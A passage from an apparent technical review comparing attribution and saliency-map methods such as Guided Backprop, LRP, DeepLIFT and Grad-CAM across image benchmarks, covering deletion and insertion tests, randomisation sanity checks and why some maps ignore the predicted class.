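The order changes between the first two rows, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even though the datasets have the same format and Gevaert and colleagues used the same network design for both. Tests on MNIST alone would have given little reason to avoid Guided Backprop or SmoothGrad. The preprint used a different statistical test and does not single out these methods as a weaker group, so the difference between the datasets may depend partly on the choice of test.

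On CIFAR-10, the coarse group consists of the Grad-CAM family, which enlarges a small map from the last convolutional layer, and XRAI, LIME and KernelSHAP, which work with whole segments of the image. The fine group consists of DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which use gradients or similar quantities to score each pixel separately, so their maps are much more detailed. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that this difference in detail explains why each group did better on some measures, and suggest that the two kinds of map may need to be evaluated differently.

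A test they could run only on the large photographs shows how a measure can favour one kind of map. They pasted an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the network's answer, onto each photograph and checked how well the highest-scored pixels covered it. Coarse maps did best, but perhaps only a few pixels of the patch changed the answer. A fine map that found exactly those pixels would then get a low score. Methods that did well on this test tended to do poorly on deletion.

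### SVHN beside CIFAR-10

The most informative comparison in the benchmark is between SVHN and CIFAR-10. They share an image size, a network design and a minimum accuracy of 90%, so neither image size nor network design can explain differences in how the methods perform. On SVHN, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat the random map on every measure. Gevaert and colleagues don't report the same result for CIFAR-10, where the coarse maps of Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did better than these three on some measures.

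The sweep is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because several of the dozen or so measures were variations on the same test, such as removing the highest-ranked pixels first and then the lowest-ranked first. Gevaert and colleagues found that such pairs gave largely redundant information. Another measure tested how stable the map was under small changes to the image, not whether it matched the network's behaviour.

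A separately trained network on CIFAR-100 produced the same split between coarse and fine maps, which makes it less likely that the CIFAR-10 result was due to chance in one training run. A researcher could reasonably have chosen DeepLIFT for house numbers without first deciding which measure mattered, but choosing a method for CIFAR-10 required that decision.

### Pairs of methods that change places

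DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP did similarly well against the random map on all the datasets, so Gevaert and colleagues compared them directly, counting the share of images on which each scored better. On MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost every measure, even though DeepSHAP takes much longer to run. The two were much closer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60–80% of images for most measures.

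Naretto and colleagues found a different trend with insertion scores. DeepSHAP was the best method on MNIST but fell far behind DeepLIFT on CIFAR-10. The values used to replace pixels may explain part of the conflict. Gevaert and colleagues used the dataset mean, which should be close to the average of the training images that DeepSHAP compares each image with, while Naretto and colleagues started their insertion test from a blurred image. Using the mean could have helped DeepSHAP on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Gevaert and colleagues, but it doesn't explain why DeepSHAP lost to DeepLIFT on MNIST in the same comparison. The benchmarks therefore give conflicting results on which of these two closely related methods holds up better in the move to photographs.

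In another test, Gevaert and colleagues replaced all the trained weights of each network with random ones and computed the maps again. A map that describes what the network has learned should change completely, so they counted a method as failing if the rank correlation between its old and new maps exceeded 0.2 in absolute value. XRAI passed on MNIST, the only dataset on which its developers had run the test, but failed on other datasets. ScoreCAM also had high correlations on many datasets. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every dataset, while the gradient, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients had low correlations throughout.

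Those low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Gevaert and colleagues note, two unrelated patterns of noise hardly correlate, which gives noisy maps an advantage in this test. XRAI's failures are harder to dismiss, and they show that even on a basic check, a good result on digits can be misleading.

### Agreement from image to image

Ranking methods by their average scores can also hide how often the order changes between images in the same dataset. Krippendorff's α is 1 if a measure ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Gevaert and colleagues found that α was low for most measures. It tended to be highest on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but showed no clear difference between the 32×32 and 224×224 datasets.

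Insertion was among the least consistent measures on all or almost all datasets. Bodria and colleagues found their large drop from MNIST to CIFAR-10 using this measure, so the ranking of methods in that comparison is less reliable than the drop itself.

Sampling noise makes the problem worse for Sensitivity-n. Gevaert and colleagues repeated the measurement 100 times on each of 256 images and found that the results varied much less when they removed whole segments than when they removed individual pixels, especially on the large photographs.

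### Several rankings of the same CIFAR-10 maps

The order can change without any change of dataset or network. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 86% accuracy, and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. They used four methods:

- sensitivity, the size of the gradient without its sign
- gradient×input, which is equivalent to ε-LRP here because the network used ReLUs
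- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores
- DeepSHAP

They added an edge detector, which ignores the network altogether, as a baseline.

They removed up to 100 pixels, about 10% of the image, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels in the attribution map. With the dataset mean as the replacement value, gradient×input did best when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first. With random colours, DeepSHAP did best. Sensitivity and deep Taylor decomposition were indistinguishable with the mean, but sensitivity did better with random colours.

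If an attribution map is good, replacing its lowest-ranked pixels first should leave the network's output nearly unchanged. In this test, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition performed best and gradient×input performed worst, with both replacement values. The edge detector, which uses no information from the network, therefore outperformed methods designed to explain it.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which concerns edges. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network uses. When the top-scoring pixels are replaced first instead, the mean colour changes the contrast of an edge without erasing it, so this replacement doesn't help the edge detector much. Random colours damage edges more, and in this test both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition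 did better with random colours than with the mean.

The second explanation is that gradient×input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to evidence against the class, so a test that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first starts with that evidence. Removing it should raise the output, but the network already gave 59% of the images a probability above 0.99, which left almost no room for a rise. Both methods did worse than a random order over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 0.8. A dataset on which a network is very confident can therefore make signed maps look bad regardless of their quality.

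The rankings also varied widely between images. Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement, reached at most 0.48, when the 100 highest-ranked pixels were replaced with the mean. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Excluding the edge detector, which was consistently poor in that test, lowered α to 0.37, and also using random colours instead of the mean lowered it to 0.13. Scores varied with the subject of the image too. Maps of frogs tended to score better than other maps when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, and worse when the lowest-ranked were.

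For DeepSHAP, the drops in output from the two orders of pixel removal had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A good map should produce a large drop in one order and a small drop in the other. The strong positive correlation suggests that both drops depend largely on how sensitive the network is to any damage to a particular image, and less on the map.

Tomsett and colleagues also compared the two replacement values while keeping the order of removal the same. The correlation across images ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the method. Gevaert and colleagues found somewhat closer agreement for deletion on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.87 between the mean and a blur and 0.85 between the mean and random values. For insertion, the correlation between the mean and random values was only 0.54. They concluded that different replacement values mostly give redundant information.

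That conclusion may be too reassuring, because these correlations measure whether the same images get high scores, not whether the same method ranks first. In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, gradient×input and DeepSHAP had the highest correlations between replacement values, 0.71 and 0.77, yet they still swapped first place. They stress that the experiment covers only one network and one dataset, so rankings may not always be this fragile.

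### Larger images and more measures

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from datasets of larger images. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 measures. Its image datasets are ImageNet, retina scans and aerial photographs. Each is paired with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another through attention. LATEC does not include MNIST or CIFAR-10.

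Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually changed little between datasets or networks, as long as the data were not too different. The main exceptions were the Grad-CAM family, whose ranks varied more between networks, and LRP, which behaved differently on transformers, where the researchers had to use other propagation rules. Gevaert and colleagues also saw few differences among their three datasets of large photographs.

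A ranking of methods on MNIST may not hold on CIFAR-10. Klein and colleagues found that the order changed substantially between images and point clouds, a very different kind of data that describes an object by a set of points in space. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the worst methods on images but did much better on point clouds.

The measures Klein and colleagues used also disagreed strongly on images. Eleven of the 20 measures test whether the map agrees with the network. The table gives ranks from 1 to 17 on these eleven, after Klein and colleagues combined the scores from all three image datasets and all three networks.

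| Method | Average rank | Insertion | Deletion | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 12 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 1 | 4 | 1 and 11 |
| Gradient×input | 7.1 | 8 | 5 | 3 and 15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 and 13 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 and 14 |
| Guided Backprop | 7.6 | 10 | 8 | 1 and 17 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 11 | 12 | 3 and 12 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 15 | 9 | 6 and 15 |
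| LRP | 12.5 | 14 | 11 | 1 and 16 |

Guided Backprop was the best of all 17 methods on two measures and the worst on another, so its average rank of 7.6 is a poor predictor of how it would do on any one measure. LRP ranked far below gradient×input, although LRP with only the ε rule would give the same map as gradient×input in a ReLU network. The gap is presumably because Klein and colleagues used a mixture of rules and included transformers, which don't use ReLUs.

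Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less across measures than random ranks would. Expected Gradients passed this test in all nine combinations of dataset and network, DeepSHAP in six, and Guided Backprop, DeepLIFT and LRP in only two. DeepSHAP has a better average rank than Expected Gradients, but Expected Gradients' good position depends less on which measure a researcher chooses.

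These rankings only compare the methods with each other. LATEC does not include a random attribution map as a baseline, and Klein and colleagues state that they did not assess how faithful any method is in absolute terms.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

In more recent results, the ranking depends more on the network. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. It did not test LRP or DeepLIFT. The networks were a ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. The study ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks.

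SmoothGrad ranked first overall on the ResNet-50 but near the bottom on the vision transformer. Grad-CAM ranked first on the transformer but fourth on the ResNet-50, where its average rank was 2.67 on ImageNet and 7.78 on CT scans. Occlusion with a sliding square ranked first on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a method should consider both the network and the type of image.

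Guided Backprop shows how a method's rank can depend on the network. According to the scores in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, it had the best average rank on ImageNet with the ResNet-50 and the worst with the vision transformer. On the transformer, its insertion and deletion scores, 0.257 and 0.163, were identical to those of the plain gradient. This is probably because Guided Backprop differs from the gradient only at ReLUs, and vision transformers normally use a smoother function instead.

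The medical rankings are less reliable than the ImageNet ones. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to the same class, which made two of the six measures useless there. One of these measures tracks the network's confidence as regions of a blurred image are restored, and the other tracks whether its answer is correct. The two should differ, but the supplement lists the same value for both in every ImageNet comparison, so the average ranks appear to count one result twice.

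Even on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, Kowsar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods, 0.630, but the worst deletion score, 0.165. Integrated Gradients scored 0.320 on insertion and 0.055 on deletion, where lower is better. In the benchmark by Bodria and colleagues, Grad-CAM had the lowest insertion score of nine methods on ImageNet, 0.21. That benchmark used VGG16 and computed the insertion score by averaging accuracy, whereas Kowsar and colleagues averaged the ResNet-50's confidence.

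## Guided Backprop, LRP and maps that ignore the predicted class

Some researchers recommend Guided Backprop over other methods, even though it did poorly in several of the removal tests. In *DCNFIS*, Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023) used it to explain image classifiers that end in a set of fuzzy rules. They chose it because, of the methods they compared, it scored highest on insertion and deletion (the "RISE metrics") and its maps looked best to them.

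They trained these classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the figures they give for each dataset, such as 99.59% for MNIST and 96.68% for CIFAR-10, are classification accuracies. They don't report insertion or deletion scores or say which images they used to compute them. For an empirical comparison of attribution methods, they refer to two of their own papers, from 2019 and 2020, and they describe the 2020 analysis as one of MNIST digits. The project began with Yeganejou's 2018 master's thesis, *Interpretable Deep Convolutional Fuzzy Networks*, which also reports accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but demonstrates interpretability only on MNIST. The recommendation is therefore weak evidence that Guided Backprop still performs well on CIFAR-10.

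Guided Backprop helped Yeganejou and colleagues find a fault. Their maps for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST showed the faint outline of a long-sleeved top. The cause was a common preparation step that subtracts the average training image from every picture. About half the classes in Fashion-MNIST are tops or dresses, so the average looks like a top. Removing this step raised test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. However, the subtraction had put the outline into the network's input, so a method that merely redraws the input would have shown it too.

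Tětková and Hansen (2023) provide better-documented support in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*. They changed ImageNet photographs in six ways, such as brightening or rotating them, and correlated each new map with the original. For rotated images, they first rotated the original map to match. They then compared how stable the map was with how stable the network's probability for the correct class was. A score of 1 means the two were equally stable. The results below are for a ResNet-50 and 391 images.

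| Method | Brightness | Rotation | Average of six changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 1.005 | 0.819 | 0.93 |
| LRP composite (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.923 | 0.796 | 0.91 |
| LRP composite (α = 2, β = −1) | 0.662 | 0.691 | 0.79 |
| Deconvnet | 0.975 | 0.434 | 0.71 |
| LRP composite (γ rule) | 0.632 | 0.480 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.468 | 0.127 | 0.29 |
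| Gradient×input | 0.330 | 0.126 | 0.27 |

Training the network on altered images made little difference. Stability alone is not a good reason to prefer a method, because an edge detector would also be very stable. If the dog in an image were rotated, the detected edges would rotate with it, whatever the network computed. Tětková and Hansen also ran a deletion test on the same maps, in which the LRP composites did well and Guided Backprop scored low.

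Guided Backprop also did well on retinal images. *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from 14 methods with lesions marked by eye specialists. For diabetic retinopathy, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad tied for first place, significantly ahead of the rest. For macular degeneration, Guided Backprop beat seven methods, including SmoothGrad, and tied with the other six (Deep Taylor decomposition and five versions of LRP). The deconvnet was worst overall.

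This is good evidence that Guided Backprop can find lesions, on two diseases and with two network designs. But the comparison tests only whether a map covers the lesions, so a method could pass by highlighting every unusual spot on the retina, even if its map would look the same for the "healthy" class.

### Two classes, one map

The example network used to explain the backward rules had one output, y = 2h₁ − h₂. Suppose it also has a second class, with the logit y′ = h₁ − 3h₂. For the same image, (2, 1), the hidden units are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. The logits are 3 and −1, so the network predicts the first class.

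| Method | Map for y | Map for y′ | Same pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 3) | (−2, 4) | No |
| Guided Backprop | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| LRP, αβ rule (α = 1, β = 0) | (2, 1) | (−2/3, −1/3) | Yes, with the signs reversed |
| LRP, ε rule (tiny ε) | (2, 3) | (−4, 4) | No |
| LRP, composite | (5/3, 4/3) | (−5/3, 2/3) | No |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2/3, 7/3) | (−14/3, 11/3) | No |

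Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so Guided Backprop's (2, 2) and (1, 1) would look identical. Both classes have a positive weight on h₁ and a negative weight on h₂. Guided Backprop discards the negative signals, which removes h₂ from both maps, although h₂ accounts for half of the 4-point gap between the logits. The αβ rule with β = 0 also leaves out h₂, and its second map has negative scores only because the second logit is negative.

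The match depends on the weights in this example. If the second logit were −h₁ + 3h₂, its Guided Backprop map would be (3, −3), very different from (2, 2). In a real network, two classes usually have positive weights on different units, so something else must happen in earlier layers for their maps to agree.

### How layers erase the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain this with a theorem about matrices. Under the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. The shares for a layer form a matrix with no negative entries. To get the attribution map, LRP starts with a vector that is zero except at the chosen class and multiplies it by each layer's matrix in turn, back to the pixels.

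A product of many non-negative matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list, so the choice of class can change only the overall size of the map or reverse its signs. Repeatedly multiplying by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how quickly this can happen. The starting lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for two classes. The last column gives the cosine between the resulting lists, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

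| Multiplications | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Each multiplication turns both lists into mixtures of the same two columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Because none of the numbers are negative, nothing can cancel, so the results always lie between the two columns in direction, and the next multiplication narrows that range again. Dividing the matrix by 3 would make each column add up to 1, as LRP's shares do, without changing any of the cosines.

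Negative entries can prevent this. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns every list by 45 degrees and lengthens it, so the two lists stay at right angles after any number of multiplications. But some matrices with negative entries still push all lists towards one direction.

The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The last condition rules out layers that never mix their inputs. It also explains why convolutional layers lose information about the class more slowly than fully connected ones. A convolution with a 1×1 filter mixes the channels at each position but not across positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. Larger filters overlap, which gradually spreads the convergence across the image.

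The theorem describes an infinite product, so it doesn't establish how much class information survives in a network with, say, 20 layers. It also doesn't cover Guided Backprop, whose backward pass applies a ReLU to the signal and so isn't a fixed matrix multiplication. For that method, Sixt and colleagues rely on experiments and on a 2018 analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who concluded that Guided Backprop tends to reconstruct the image instead of explaining the decision.

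### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Sixt and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. To measure convergence, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, passed these back to the image, and repeated the process with different random numbers. If the resulting maps point in nearly the same direction, the information from the late layer has been lost on the way.

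On the ImageNet networks, almost every method with a modified backward pass reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, including Guided Backprop, the deconvnet and Deep Taylor decomposition. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1 also converged, despite its negative scores. Only ε-LRP and DeepLIFT clearly did not converge. Larger values of α and β slowed convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisy.

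They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave almost the same VGG-16 map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

The result for the small CIFAR-10 network makes it less likely that this problem explains part of the difference between the datasets, even though CIFAR-10 networks usually have more layers than MNIST networks. The median cosine for the αβ rule was already above 0.999999 with only six layers, so a deeper network would have almost no class information left to lose. An MNIST network with three or four layers may also lose much of the class information, but the experiment did not include one.

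The loss of class information is also hard to notice on either dataset. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, and a CIFAR-10 photograph normally shows one main object. Highlighting that object gives a plausible map even if the method would highlight it for every class. Deletion tests miss the problem too, because they usually follow only the predicted class. Sixt and colleagues point out that ROAR, the test that retrains the network, doesn't expose it either. Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients scored about equally badly on ROAR, although only Guided Backprop loses the class.

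DeepLIFT is the exception among the modified methods because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Negative relevance becomes positive when it passes through a negative weight. In the worked network, this is how x₂ gets credit for raising the first logit through h₂. Guided Backprop discards the signal at h₂ before this can happen. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of DeepLIFT that kept positive and negative relevance separate but was otherwise unchanged. It converged like the other methods, which is strong evidence that this interaction is what keeps DeepLIFT from converging. DeepLIFT's scores can therefore still depend on the class, but this does not establish that they are correct.

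### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case against Guided Backprop in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They proposed the kind of randomisation test that Gevaert and colleagues later ran, but replaced the trained weights with random ones one layer at a time, starting at the output. They tested an Inception v3 network on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but did not use CIFAR-10.

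The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop's map didn't change, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM also failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient×input gave a more ambiguous result. The correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the correlation between absolute scores stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. These methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, so the map partly reproduces the image. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where the black background scores zero for any network. A neat heatmap of a digit is therefore very weak evidence that the method works.

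In a second experiment, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing general about what a 0 looks like. Guided Backprop's map of an MNIST 0 differed somewhat from its map for a network trained on the true labels, but both maps gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Guided Backprop responds to some of a network's weights, despite the claim that it responds to none. Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the original code that had kept its maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own tests, Guided Backprop was insensitive to the later layers, which is still a serious fault because those layers determine the class. It also failed on every dataset in the test by Gevaert and colleagues, including CIFAR-10.

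### The dispute over randomisation

The results also depend on how one compares the maps. An earlier short paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that the gradient and Integrated Gradients also gave similar maps for random and trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly objected, and the group addressed their concerns in the longer paper, where the gradient passed.

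*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more basic objection, that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a method may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures containing both a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared their maps with those of a random network. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed clearly from the random network's. On this evidence, the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over Guided Backprop.

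This is a good reply to the claim that Guided Backprop is no better than an edge detector, since an edge detector would outline both objects for every network. It is a weaker reply to Sixt and colleagues, because the two networks were trained differently. Their early layers probably responded to different objects, and Guided Backprop does depend on the early layers. A direct test of class sensitivity would use a single network that can recognise both objects and compare its maps for each.

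*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the order of randomisation. When randomisation starts at the output, the trained lower layers at first still respond to the same edges and textures, so some similarity between the maps is reasonable. Gevaert and colleagues noted that the test also favours noisy maps.

These objections make the randomisation test less reliable for ranking methods. They matter less for the experiments that changed only the class and kept the same network, because Guided Backprop's failure there doesn't depend on what a random network should produce.

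### Which versions of LRP are affected

The theorem applies to the αβ rule with β = 0 and related rules, not to LRP as a whole. Sixt and colleagues treat the ε rule as a gradient method because of its link to gradient×input. Bodria and colleagues' benchmark used the ε rule for LRP, so maps that ignore the predicted class cannot explain why its LRP scores fell between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

With composite LRP, using the ε rule in only the top layer of the worked network is enough to give the two classes different maps. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, Sixt and colleagues found that the composite map changed when they randomised the top of the network. But the change mostly brightened or dimmed whole regions and left the fine detail within them the same.

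Composite LRP did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network averages each feature over the whole image just before its only fully connected layer. Every position therefore receives the same signal during the backward pass, and the convolutional layers erase most of the differences between classes. The ResNet-20 networks used for CIFAR-10 end the same way, so composite LRP may have the same weakness there.

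Composite LRP has nevertheless done very well at finding relevant areas. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect two defects in barley grains, a pink fungal infection and missing skin, with about 96% accuracy. An annotator marked the visible signs of infection on 173 grains and of missing skin on 145. One LRP composite agreed best with these marks in every comparison. It also ranked first overall for both defects, ahead of 12 other methods and an average of several maps. Its convolutional layers used the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which converged fastest in the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

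Another LRP composite, with the γ rule in the convolutional layers, came second to last for missing skin. Guided Backprop ranked fifth for the infection and tenth for missing skin. The deconvnet, which had matched the specialists' marks worst in the retinal study, ranked above Guided Backprop on both defects. A recommendation of "LRP" or Guided Backprop for one kind of image therefore can't safely be applied to another.

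The grain results are compatible with the maps ignoring the predicted class. Each network made a single yes-or-no classification of one grain on a blank background, so a map could locate the damaged patch with little information about the class. Stability under changes such as rotation also counted for a third of the overall ranking, which favours maps that depend mainly on the image.

A map that matches the annotator's marks may show the disease well but explain the network's prediction poorly. Tětková and colleagues ran a deletion test using the annotator's marks in place of an attribution map. The marks scored 0.499 for missing skin but only 0.180 for the infection, where a higher score means a faster drop in the network's output. For infected grains, the network seems to have relied on something other than the areas the annotator thought important.

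### Class sensitivity in the Grad-CAM family

Methods without a modified backward pass can also give nearly the same map for different classes. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested five methods from the Grad-CAM family and a new method of its own. It compared each method's maps for the network's two most likely classes, measuring what share of the top 5% of pixels they had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This threshold is lenient, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%.

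| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Ablation-CAM | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| LayerCAM | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| ScoreCAM | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| CASE | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

(Results on ImageNet. The methods differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps.)

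Grad-CAM thus failed on three of four networks, although it had passed the randomisation test. The two tests measure different things, because a map can depend heavily on what a network has learned and still be much the same for its top two classes. These classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the network may use the same part of the photograph for both, so even an accurate map can fail. Comparing unrelated classes would be a fairer test of whether a method can tell classes apart.

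The CASE method tries to isolate what separates a class from its rivals. It takes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the feature maps of a late layer, and the average gradient for the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. It then subtracts the part of the first gradient that lies along the second:

g⊥ = g − (g · r / |r|²) r

Here g is the gradient for the class and r is the average gradient for its rivals. In the worked network, the gradients with respect to the hidden units are g = (2, −1) for the first class and r = (1, −3) for the second. Since g · r = 5 and |r|² = 10, the result is (2, −1) − 0.5 × (1, −3) = (1.5, 0.5). The weight on h₂ changes from negative to positive. This makes sense when comparing the two classes, because h₂ lowers the first logit by 1 but the second by 3, so it favours the first.

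DenseNet was the only network on which every method passed. Williamson and colleagues retrained it five times on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, and every method passed each time. Small photographs alone therefore don't make these maps ignore the predicted class. The choice of layer mattered more. When they read the feature maps from DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, only ScoreCAM and CASE still passed on ImageNet. The last convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active channels per class on average, and different classes seem to have activated different channels. Nearly all channels were active in the normalisation layer.

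Maps that were more class-specific did not reliably score better on deletion. When Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels, VGG's confidence fell by an average of 0.132 for CASE and 0.154 for LayerCAM, even though LayerCAM had failed the class test on that network. Removing evidence that several classes share can lower a network's confidence more than removing the details that distinguish them.

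## Whether explanations change when predictions change

Removal tests compare one attribution map with one network's response to a damaged image. Prediction–explanation agreement can also mean that two maps are similar when the predictions they explain are nearly the same, and different when the predictions differ. The two maps can come from two networks given the same image or from one network given two versions of it.

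Even perfect maps can break the requirement that explanations change when predictions change and stay the same when they don't. For example, if an image has two pixels, *a* and *b*, that both have the value 1, a network that outputs *a* and one that outputs *b* make the same prediction, but their correct maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Conversely, a classifier may tell a 4 from a 9 by the gap at the top of the digit, so its maps for the two answers could highlight the same pixels. The requirement is therefore reasonable as a tendency over many cases, but a low score doesn't always mean the maps are wrong.

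### Thirty thousand networks of one design

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, tested this tendency on a collection of networks that Unterthiner and colleagues published in 2020. The collection contains 30,000 trained networks for each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. All the networks have the same architecture, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters, and the same random seed. They differ only in their randomly drawn training settings, such as the learning rate, the activation function, the spread of the starting weights and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights during training).

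This is the cleanest comparison between the datasets because the network design stays the same from digits to photographs. The networks also seem to receive CIFAR-10 and SVHN images in greyscale, since the parameter count is fixed and three colour channels would need more weights in the first layer than one.

However, networks this small classify photographs poorly. Karimi and colleagues sorted the networks for each dataset into eight bands by accuracy, five of which appear below.

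| Networks, ranked by accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4–11% | 1–11% | 7–17% | 5–15% |
| Middle fifth | 35–73% | 47–68% | 19.5–19.6% | 25–33% |
| 80th–90th percentile | 89–95% | 76–82% | 33–51% | 38–46% |
| 95th–99th percentile | 96–97% | 84–85% | 59–65% | 50–52% |
| Top 1% | 97–98% | 85–88% | 65–78% | 50–57% |

The best CIFAR-10 networks were no more accurate than mediocre MNIST networks. On SVHN, the middle fifth of networks had almost identical accuracy, probably because they predicted the most common digit for nearly every image.

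### Training settings as treatments

Karimi and colleagues analyse each training setting like a treatment in a medical trial. To measure the effect of the optimiser Adam, for example, they compare the predictions that networks trained with Adam and networks trained with other optimisers make for a given image, averaging over all the other settings. Because the settings were random, a systematic difference should come from the optimiser. They make the same comparison for the attribution maps. If maps mainly reflect predictions, a treatment that changes an image's prediction a lot should also change its map a lot.

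Subtracting one map from another pixel by pixel is a crude way to measure this change, so they use a kernel, a function *k* that measures how similar two lists of numbers are:

effect = k(u, u) − 2k(u, v) + k(v, v)

Here u and v are two predictions or two maps. For most of the study, the kernel is

k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

where ‖u − v‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two lists and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The kernel equals 1 for identical lists, so the effect simplifies to 2 − 2k(u, v). With γ = 1, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) give an effect of 0.33, while the opposite predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1.73. Three other kernels produced similar patterns on 100 CIFAR-10 images, so the results do not seem to depend much on this choice.

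The study covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, but not Guided Backprop, LRP or DeepLIFT. To make the four methods comparable, Karimi and colleagues rescaled the maps and set all negative scores to zero. Removing the negative scores discards evidence against a class, which may have weakened the measured link between predictions and maps for the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

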